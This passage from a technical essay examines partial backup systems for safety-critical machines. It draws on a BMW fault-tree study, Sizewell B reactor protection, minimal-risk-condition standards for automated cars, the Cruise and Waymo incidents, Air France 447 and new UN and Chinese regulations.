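*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) compared full and reduced backups for an automated car. The researchers, from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, described each design as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a dangerous event and works down to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. A dynamic fault tree can also represent the order of events. For example, a broken switch does harm only if it breaks before the car needs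 it. Software then converted each tree into a model of all the car's possible states and calculated the probability of failure.

All the designs divide driving into perceiving the surroundings, planning a path, and controlling actuators such as the powertrain and brakes. They differ in how they duplicate perception and planning.

The three-channel design has three full copies, each built to integrity level ASIL B. A voter built to ASIL D, the strictest level, excludes a channel that gives a wrong result.

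The safety-path design pairs a full "nominal" path, which has no integrity level, with a reduced safety path built to ASIL D. The nominal path includes comfort functions that safe driving does not require. The safety path runs as a hot standby, does less perception and planning, and calculates a range of safe trajectories. If the nominal path's trajectory falls outside that range, the safety path takes control.

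In the fallback-path design, the main path is built to ASIL D and detects its own hardware failures. It reports them to a switch, which activates a reduced fallback path kept on cold standby.

Ghadhab and colleagues assumed that each main driving processor would have a permanent fault once every 100,000 hours and a transient fault, which soon disappears, once every 10,000 hours. Sensors, actuators and smaller control units would each fail once every 10 million hours. The car needed two of its four sensors and all four of its actuators. Each processor had a safety mechanism that caught 99 percent of faults at ASIL D, 90 percent at ASIL B and 60 percent with no integrity level. The mechanism itself would fail once every 100,000 hours.

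The table gives the results for a car with a working life of 10,000 hours. "Degraded" means the car still drives safely but with reduced functions. The safety-path design appears twice because Ghadhab and colleagues tried it on different hardware.

| Design | Mean time to failure, in hours | Failed within 10,000 hours | Failed or degraded within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full channels | 8.6 × 10⁴ | 1.6% | No degraded mode |
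| Nominal and safety paths | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Nominal and safety paths, other hardware | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Main and fallback paths | 3.1 × 10⁵ | 1.0% | 1.6% |

By mean time to failure, the best designs with reduced backups last almost four times as long as the three full channels. But 86,000 hours is nearly ten years of continuous driving, far more than the car will do in its life. Over the 10,000 hours that matter to its owner, the difference is smaller, with failure probabilities of 1.6 percent and 1.0 percent.

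The advantage of the reduced backups comes mainly from how many failures the car can survive, and has little to do with their being reduced. The three-channel car fails when any two channels fail. In the better version of the safety-path design, two processors run the safety path, and the car fails only when both of them and the nominal path have failed. In the other version, which uses different hardware, one processor runs the safety path, so two failures are enough to make the car fail, and the mean time to failure falls to nearly that of the three-channel car. That processor also checks its own calculations more thoroughly, catching 99.9 percent of faults, but Ghadhab and colleagues assumed that the extra work would raise its fault rates tenfold.

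In a variant of the safety-path design that ran everything on a single driving processor, six percent of cars failed within 10,000 hours. None of those cars entered a degraded mode first, because the fault that disabled the nominal path also disabled its backup.

Even with separate processors, nearly all the cars that failed did so directly from full operation, so the reduced backup never drove. In the better safety-path version and the fallback-path design, the chance of such a failure was 1.0 percent, the same as the total chance of failure to the precision given. On the other hardware, it was 1.1 percent out of a total of 1.2 percent. Part of the reason is that some components had no backup. If four actuators each fail on average once every ten million hours, the chance of losing at least one within 10,000 hours is 0.4 percent, and adding a second driving computer does not reduce it.

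Driving on in degraded mode, by contrast, added almost no risk, because a second random fault is very unlikely to occur soon after the first. If the car could drive for only one hour after losing its full functions, its lifetime chance of degrading and then failing within that hour was about 4 in 100 million for the better safety-path version and less than 1 in 100 million for the fallback-path design.

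The model counts the car as operating safely whenever the reduced path has control, which amounts to setting *k* to 1 and leaves out the main weakness of a thin backup. The published figures allow a rough correction. In the better safety-path version, 5.2 percent of cars fail or degrade and 1.0 percent fail directly, so the reduced path takes over in about 4.2 percent. If it handled only 90 percent of those takeovers, failures would rise from 1.0 to about 1.4 percent. If *k* were below roughly 0.86, the three full channels would be safer.

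The same correction hardly affects the fallback-path design. Its reduced path takes over in only about 0.6 percent of cars, so even if that path failed every time, total failures would be 1.6 percent, the same as for three full channels. The reduced path is seldom needed because the main path is built to a strict integrity level. A learned driver would be hard to build to ASIL D, so it is more like the nominal path of the other design, where the backup's ability matters much more.

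Ghadhab and colleagues warn that their rates do not necessarily reflect reality and have no bearing on BMW's actual cars. At these rates, every design fails at least about once in a million hours, while the limit they give for ASIL D is one hardware failure in 100 million hours. The comparison is also uneven because the designs differ in both detection coverage and how much their backups can do.

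The study also assumes that the perception and planning functions contain no design faults, which is a more serious limit for AI. A network that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would never count as failing in this model, because its processor is working correctly. For the same reason, the model excludes correlated errors in the three full channels, even though such errors could lead the voter to approve a mistake. The study is good evidence that reduced backups can protect against broken hardware as well as full ones do, but it gives no evidence about how well either kind handles the errors of a learned driving system.

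### Covering the frequent faults at Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide which failures a partial backup should cover. Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, has been generating electricity since February 1995, according to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). It has two protection systems that detect dangerous conditions, shut the reactor down and start safety equipment such as emergency cooling. The primary one is based on computers, and the simpler secondary one is not.

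While both systems were still in development, the energy minister Michael Spicer said in a parliamentary answer that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system was therefore designed to provide thin redundancy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes the finished system. Its electronics are simple and conventional, and it votes using "laddic" modules, which perform logic with magnetic cores instead of software. Older British reactors had used the same kind of equipment. The two systems come from different companies and have separate sensors, power distribution boards and devices for shutting down the reactor. Where both have to detect the same fault, they measure different quantities, or the same quantity in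 different ways, wherever practicable.

The secondary system covers all the "frequent" faults in the station's safety analysis. A fault here is an event that calls for protection, such as a loss of cooling flow, not a failure of the protection system. ONR defines frequent faults as those that occur more than once in a thousand years, and describes diverse protection against them as long-established British practice. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a newer reactor, the UK EPR, applies the same threshold when it examines whether each safety function has a diverse backup.

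Faults are sorted by frequency because a fault causes harm only if the protection system misses it. If the fault is very rare, the combination may be rare enough without a second system. Suppose a reactor has one frequent fault that occurs once every ten years and 20 rare ones that each occur once in 10,000 years, and that the primary system misses one fault in 10,000. This miss rate is an assumption, since the IAEA reports a claim of about that level for Sizewell B's secondary system but gives no figure for the primary.

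| | Frequent fault | 20 rare faults together |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per year | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Missed per year, primary system only | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Missed per year, with a secondary for the frequent fault | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The secondary system in this example covers only one of the 21 faults, but that fault accounts for 98 percent of the primary's failures. The backup's *k* is therefore 0.98, and it reduces the total rate of missed faults from about 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. *A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA* (Hudson, 2024) reports that Sizewell B's designers aimed for less than one uncontrolled release of radiation in a million years, or 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Missed faults in the example are ten times as frequent as that with the primary alone and a fifth as frequent with the thin secondary, and not every missed fault would lead to a release.

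In theory, a full secondary system would reduce the total further, to about 1 × 10⁻⁹ per year. That figure relies on multiplying two failure probabilities of one in 10,000, which is valid only if the systems fail independently. In *The reliability of the Sizewell ‘B’ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) found that the allowance for common-mode (or common-cause) failures, rather than random failures, limited the reliability claimed for the two systems. An engineer would therefore have trouble defending a figure as low as 1 × 10⁻⁹, and the practical benefit of covering the rare faults is probably smaller than the table suggests.

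The IAEA lists several factors for designers to consider besides the frequency of a fault, including its consequences, the time operators have to act, and whether a small change in conditions could suddenly make matters much worse. Countries differ in what they require, and backups range from a few functions that share the primary's sensors to systems that do nearly everything the primary does. The IAEA also warns that extra backup functions make the plant more complex and raise the risk of a needless shutdown.

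Covering frequent events works well in the example because the primary is equally likely to miss a frequent fault and a rare one. A learned driver probably handles rare situations less reliably, because it has seen far fewer examples of them. If the primary in the example still missed one frequent fault in 10,000 but missed one rare fault in 100, the rare faults would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per year and the frequent one only 1 × 10⁻⁵. The same secondary system would then have a *k* of about one third instead of 0.98. Designers of a backup for a learned driver therefore need to rank situations by how often the driver fails in them, which can give a very different order from ranking by how often the car meets them.

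## When stopping is not safe enough

Under capability coverage, a takeover counts as a success if the backup can handle the failure. For most backups in cars and trucks, this means stopping the vehicle, so the figure is reliable only to the extent that stopping is safe. The case for such a backup depends on three assumptions: that a safe state exists, that the backup can reach it from wherever the primary fails, and that the state stays safe until help comes. If all three are true, the backup does not have to read traffic lights or find the destination, and engineers can leave out most of what makes driving hard.

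The argument works well for a factory robot, because cutting the power and applying the brakes stops the arm almost at once, in any position, and it can stay there for days. Stopping is nearly as safe for a robotaxi on a quiet residential street, but far less safe for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, in a long tunnel or on a railway crossing.

### What "minimal risk" means

J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International, defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system must cope without a human within its operational design domain, and at Level 5 it must do so everywhere. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

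The definition requires only a reduction in risk, although "minimal" suggests the lowest risk available. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records a similar change in the British standards body's own vocabulary. In January 2020, BSI defined the term as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, it defined the term as a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

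A deeper problem, according to an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, is that a car's own shortcomings help set the standard it has to meet, because J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with "the type and extent of the system failure". The essay proposes two terms instead. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the driving system.

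If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so the car is expected to stop in its lane. If a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can do, but the driving system has failed, because the wheels, brakes and road would have allowed a better stop.

The essay argues that without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition were whatever the car can manage, a car that can only stop in its lane would always reach it. Any Level 3 car that stops when its driver fails to respond would then qualify as Level 4.

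The choice of definition can greatly change a thin backup's capability coverage, *k*. Suppose a backup that can only stop in its lane takes control 100 times, and in 70 of those cases a working driving system could have reached the shoulder. The backup succeeded all 100 times by the attainable standard, so *k* is 1, but only 30 times by the expected standard, which makes *k* 0.3. The second figure is a better measure of the danger to passengers, but it requires deciding where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins. That boundary is tricky to draw, according to the essay, and a part such as the brake actuator could belong to either.

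### Lane, shoulder or a chosen place

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, a carmaker group, sorted these stops into two kinds in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019). In a "park vehicle" stop, the car leaves the traffic lane and parks, while in a "stop-in-path" it makes a controlled stop where it is. The table divides the range more finely and gives rough time estimates for a car at motorway speed.

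| Where the car stops | What it must sense | Steering | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Little, if the braking is fixed in advance | None | Seconds |
| In its lane | The lane markings and the traffic ahead | Enough to follow a bend | Seconds |
| On the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind, and whether the shoulder is clear | One or more lane changes | Tens of seconds, or longer in dense traffic |
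| At a chosen place, such as a car park | Everything on the way, perhaps including junctions and signals | Ordinary driving | Minutes |

Each step down the table leaves the car in a better place but requires a more capable backup. By the last row, the backup needs most of the primary's abilities, at least for a few kilometres. It also has to keep working for longer. The consortium describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and uses up its reserve before it can reach the side of the road.

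A more ambitious manoeuvre can be more dangerous than an in-lane stop. Changing lanes with no view to the rear may put the car in front of a truck, whereas stopping in its lane at least gives following drivers a chance to brake. The consortium prefers parking but accepts that a car may stop in its path after a broken axle, on a flooded road, or when several sensors contradict one another. It recommends that a car always be able to make a controlled in-lane stop, even while trying to park, and that it have a way to stay in place without power. The consortium did not specify when a car should abandon the attempt to park, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria for that decision.

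What J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy ranks below all of these. The vehicle stops itself because the driving system can no longer do anything. The consortium's examples of causes include an insect swarm that blinds several sensors at once and a cyberattack with no known countermeasure. From outside, this may look exactly like an in-lane stop by a working backup, but no system on board is monitoring the road.

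### Waiting for help

A stopped car's safety depends on the traffic around it. Suppose the car blocks a motorway lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, and a recovery crew takes 30 minutes to arrive. About 600 drivers have to notice the car and avoid it. If each has one chance in 100,000 of hitting it, the chance of a crash is about 0.6 percent.

That risk is worth taking to survive a real failure. In the earlier example of a partial backup with a good monitor, the primary fails 100 times in a million hours and the backup takes over successfully about 89 times. If all 89 takeovers ended in such a lane, they would lead to about 0.5 crashes, compared with the 11 failures that the backup does not handle. But if the monitor also raises a false alarm every 100 hours, the fleet makes 10,000 needless stops, which lead to about 60 crashes. If a car on the shoulder were ten times less likely to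 be hit, the needless stops would lead to about six. The figures are invented, but they show that a fleet whose monitor often raises false alarms has much more reason to pay for a backup that can leave the lane.

The calculation also treats each stop as a separate event. But one cause can stop many cars at once, as happened to Waymo's fleet during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Help then takes longer to reach each car, and the stopped cars may block the roads that the helpers need.

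### Planning the stop before the failure

A backup that can't plan a path can still make a better stop if the main planner gives it one in advance. Duvallet's *Fallback* describes how the driverless-truck company Kodiak AI does this. During normal driving, the planner computes both the truck's normal path and a fallback path that would bring it to a controlled stop in a safe location. A separate controller on a purpose-built safety computer follows the normal path, and switches to the fallback path it already has if the truck detects a serious fault.

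The planner therefore does the difficult work while all its sensors and computers are available. Afterwards the controller only has to follow a path, a much smaller job, so it is easier to build to a strict standard. Each truck is to have two of these safety computers. According to Duvallet, the truck continuously checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components, including tyre pressure, wiring, sensors and the driving software. Kodiak tests the fallback in simulation and on a track, where engineers deliberately cause faults near objects and on curves.

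A plan made in advance starts to go out of date immediately. Stopping on a shoulder may take a truck 15 seconds or more, and another vehicle could pull onto it in that time. Duvallet does not say how often the planner updates the fallback, or how much the truck can still sense while carrying it out. The plan also includes any mistakes the planner made. If the primary mistook a closed shoulder for an open one, the safety computer will drive the truck there.

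Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, developed a backup that addresses the first of these weaknesses. It too follows an emergency path that the main system has prepared, but it has its own long-range sensing and short-range sensing all around the vehicle. It checks the path for collisions and adjusts the vehicle's speed along it. This backup is still thin, since it does not choose a new destination, but it can stop short if someone steps into the way. This looks like a good compromise between a blind stop and a second full driving system for most hardware failures, because the backup can respond to changes on the road without having to understand the whole scene.

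### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi made a collision in San Francisco worse by leaving the traffic lane, which is normally the better choice. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their findings, published in January 2024, give the fullest account of the incident.

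The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before it stopped again.

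Cruise explained the second movement in its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had classified the impact as a side collision. It kept the car still after some types of collision, but after a side collision it moved the car out of traffic to avoid creating a further hazard. Exponent found that a left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It stopped the car only after detecting irregular wheel movement.

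California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said in its order that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

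The Cruise car's primary system pulled over with every computer and sensor working, so no backup took over. The case still matters for backups because any backup that can pull over has to determine whether it should. A thinner backup that could only brake and stay put would also have hit the woman, but it would not have dragged her.

Before a car moves after a collision, its driving system needs to determine what the car hit, on which side, and whether anyone could be underneath. A clear path to the kerb does not establish any of this, and roof-mounted sensors cannot directly see under the car. The best evidence may come from the seconds before impact, if a person was in view close to the car and then disappeared without walking away. Other signs are wheels turning at different speeds or the car moving less than its motor should move it.

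If the collision also disables the primary, a backup that starts observing the road only when it takes control has no record of a person who was there two seconds earlier. The backup would have to run as a hot standby and keep its own short history of nearby people, or treat any recent impact as a reason to remain still. Remaining still is much easier to build. It can be dangerous on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle, but those situations are probably rarer than collisions in which someone may be lying close to the wheels.

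### Vehicles that cannot stop where they are

Unlike a car, which can stop in its lane, an aircraft in flight must reach a runway to be safe, and on an ocean crossing the nearest one may be hours away. Regulators limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from an airport, often to 180 minutes of flying time on one engine. A flight-control backup on such a route must hold the aircraft steady for up to three hours and then land it, possibly in bad weather.

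A backup that has to keep a plane flying for hours also needs to be more reliable than one that only has to stop a car. If a backup fails on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-second stop in a car is about 3 in 10 million. Over three hours in the air it is 3 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times higher. A backup that is reliable enough for a car can therefore be far too unreliable for an airliner.

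The Soyuz capsule cannot stop either, but it has a thin backup that works, called ballistic re-entry. In a normal descent, the capsule's off-centre weight tilts it slightly, which produces a little lift. The control system rolls the capsule to direct this lift, so that the descent is gentler and ends near the recovery teams. In a ballistic re-entry, the capsule spins slowly so that the lift cancels out over each turn, and it falls along a steeper path.

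In an unguided descent, deceleration reaches about eight or nine times normal gravity, compared with four or five in a guided one. The crews of Soyuz TMA-1 in 2003 and Soyuz TMA-11 in April 2008 both went through unguided descents and landed more than 400 kilometres from their targets. Both crews survived. Rescuers took hours to reach the TMA-1 capsule, but it was on open steppe, where waiting was fairly safe.

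All three claims of the safe-state argument hold for Soyuz because its designers built the vehicle to make them true. A blunt capsule with a parachute can land on almost any flat ground, so its backup does not have to steer it to a precise landing site. The Space Shuttle had wings and needed a runway, which is one reason its backup software had to do nearly everything the primary did during entry. A trucking company can make a similar choice. If it runs its trucks only on motorways with wide shoulders, it can use a thinner backup than if it also sends them through tunnels and over narrow bridges.

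Under NASA's guidance on failure tolerance, engineers compare the time needed to recover from each dangerous failure with the time before it becomes catastrophic. They mark the phases of flight in which recovery would take too long as "blackout zones". A programme that can't remove such a zone must submit a formal request to accept the risk, and NASA does not approve blanket requests. An operator of driverless cars could similarly mark each stretch of road from which the backup could not reach an acceptable stopping place.

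### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond, but the car may begin at once if there is a severe failure. The original text required the car to slow down within its lane, with hazard lights on, and aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It applied only up to 60 kilometres an hour, but amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes. Stopping in lane is much harder to justify at 130 kilometres an hour than in a slow traffic jam, where it was a reasonable fallback.

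A broader set of UN rules covers automated driving systems of Level 3 and above. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two forms, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union's members. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt through their own lawmaking.

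The binding version, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it could take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

The new rules replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", a weaker and probably more accurate term. They specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, so they cover almost every kind of backup from thin to nearly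 full.

There is more guidance for a car that leaves its operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 SAE proposed wording requiring every such car to aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a human who can take over. But SAE also pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the objection, manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not that it reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Regulators could therefore miss the evidence they need to judge whether in-lane stops are safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September the United Kingdom listed the definition of the condition, and a vehicle's obligations after reaching it, among the questions still open.

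The draft template also covered what a vehicle should do after a collision, which is where the Cruise car went wrong. The vehicle was to remain "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's (2026) comments to NHTSA. The alliance, which represents carmakers, objected that police or rescuers may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A later guidance proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes an exception for cases where someone has to move the vehicle before anyone can verify that its driving system still works. It also allows a safety agent to drive the vehicle manually. These provisions leave the decision to move to a person who can look under the car, which the evidence from San Francisco supports.

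China's rules are more specific about where to stop. In February, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported a draft that would make Level 3 cars pull over if the driver did not respond. China published the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim for the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. A Level 4 system may stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

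This rules out a car that always stops in its lane when the driver is asleep and everything else is working. It may still allow a thin backup that stops the car in its lane after the main computer fails, if that counts as a severe failure. The exception resembles the "attainable" condition from the Stanford essay, because the requirement depends on what the car can still do. A manufacturer that left side-facing sensors out of its backup could argue that the roadside was unsafe to reach, and the approval authority would have to decide whether to accept a limit the manufacturer had designed in.

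The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Countries that signed the agreement behind the UN template are expected to begin considering the template for their own law, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) notes that they may decline if they explain why in writing. On 31 July NHTSA opened a comment period, which runs until July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may cover behaviour after a crash.

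## When people must supply what the backup lacks

Many thin backups leave part of the job to a pilot, driver, patient or remote operator. If a crashed car has to stay where it is until a safety agent moves it, the agent is part of the backup. The Space Shuttle's backup software could not take control until an astronaut pressed a switch.

The earlier failure calculation can include this person. If the backup handles a share *k* of the detected failures and the person handles a share *h* of the rest, together they cover *k* + (1 − *k*)*h*. The partial backup with the better monitor, with *k* = 0.9, left 11 failures per million hours. A person who copes nine times out of ten would reduce that to about two, and one who copes half the time would reduce it to about six. *h* depends on which ability the system has lost, how the person finds out, and how much time is left.

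### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, the accident began when the aircraft lost its airspeed readings for about a minute.

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each supplying a separate measuring system. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked all three within seconds of each other, a common-cause failure. The autopilot needs at least two valid sources, so it disconnected, and the automatic throttle disconnected soon after.

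The flight controls also changed mode. On an A330 the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus calls the rules the computers follow "control laws".

| Control law | Effect of the stick | Defence against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a pitching force and a rate of roll | Computers keep the wing below its stalling angle |
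| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law for pitch, but moves the roll surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves all the surfaces directly | Warning only |

A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. In normal law the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

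The computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. They switch to alternate 2 if those two also disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second. Flight 447 entered a variant called alternate 2B, which has no stall protection and no display of the safe speed limits. The aircraft could still fly in this degraded mode, provided the pilots kept it at a safe angle and speed.

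The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and then mentions alternate law. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
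| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls up. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns at about this time. The aircraft is falling at some 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stops. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

The copilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

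### What the mode change caused

The failure left the crew with an aircraft that was harder to fly. A gust rolled it 8.4 degrees to the right in the first two seconds, and in alternate 2 its roll response to the stick was unfamiliar. The automatic throttle had also left the engines at 84 percent of their rated speed, although level flight required about 95 percent.

The aircraft climbed because of the pilot's inputs. BEA simulated the flight without them and found that the aircraft would have kept rolling slowly, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The simulation was valid only until 2:10:54, but by then the real aircraft had climbed more than 2,000 feet. The pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The control surfaces followed the stick throughout the flight. In normal law the same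 inputs would not have stalled the aircraft, so the accident required both the loss of protection and the crew's handling.

The way the crew learned of the problem made a correct response less likely. According to BEA, if designers rely on a crew to act, the signs of a problem must be noticeable enough to interrupt what the pilots are doing and must point quickly to the right procedure. The pilots must also have rehearsed the first actions until they are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest doing something else.

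Flight 447 fell short on all of these. The first clear sign was the autopilot's disconnection alarm, which gave no cause. The flight computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed readings, but the warning screen didn't show this. It listed consequences, including a maximum speed to observe but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, at one point indicating a climb.

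Even the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. From then on, lowering the nose could restart the warning and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the restarted warning by pulling up.

The procedure for lost airspeed required the pilots to turn off the automatic systems and set a pitch angle and thrust that would keep the aircraft flying safely. Both noticed within seconds that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the procedure.

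This part of the job required little of the broad judgement expected of people. The pitch and roll sensors still worked, and an automatic mode that kept the wings level and held a suitable pitch and thrust would probably have been enough for the minute without airspeed readings. That thin backup would have covered the task that the crew failed to do.

### Thirteen crews that coped

BEA also studied 13 previous losses of reliable airspeed readings on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed in every case, and one aircraft went without a valid speed for 3 minutes 20 seconds. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, they kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

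Most crews therefore seem to have coped with this failure, but the evidence is limited. Thirteen successes in 13 attempts are statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in five. BEA could study only flights with enough data, so it left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM that had no crew report. Both pilots on that flight initially pulled the nose up, as happened on flight 447. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

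BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the airspeed procedure. They mostly held their normal attitude or descended until the readings came back. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control, because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. The good outcomes hid that crews were not using the safeguard the safety case relied on.

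The pilots of flight 447 were qualified, each with between about 2,900 and 11,000 flying hours. Both copilots had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator some months earlier. But the exercise did not include the many warning messages they saw over the Atlantic, and neither had trained at high altitude in the procedure for airspeed failure or in flying by hand. BEA concluded that the safety model assumed a crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but a badly surprised crew may be unable to do either.

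### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The people who help a robotaxi usually work remotely, and they may be helping many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice.

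The cars still had all their own abilities, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

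The city's records give a better idea of the disruption. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Even if all of them happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings had no such delay. The stoppages still trapped fire engines and buses behind stationary cars.

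Emergency workers then had trouble reaching anyone who could help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county transport authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had delayed both its help for the cars and its answers on the hotline. Both sides agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

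Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, though the software determined how often the cars needed an answer and therefore how many staff the company needed.

### One car and a thousand cars

In a simple model with invented figures, a small need for help can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute, so the ten can answer 600 requests an hour. A car stands still while it waits, so it sends no further requests until it is moving again. The table shows the length at which the queue settles.

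| Situation | Requests per hour of driving, per car | Workers | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.25 | 10 | About 4 | About 1 minute |
| Power cut | 2 | 10 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 2 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, half the requests | 1 | 10 | 400 | 40 minutes |

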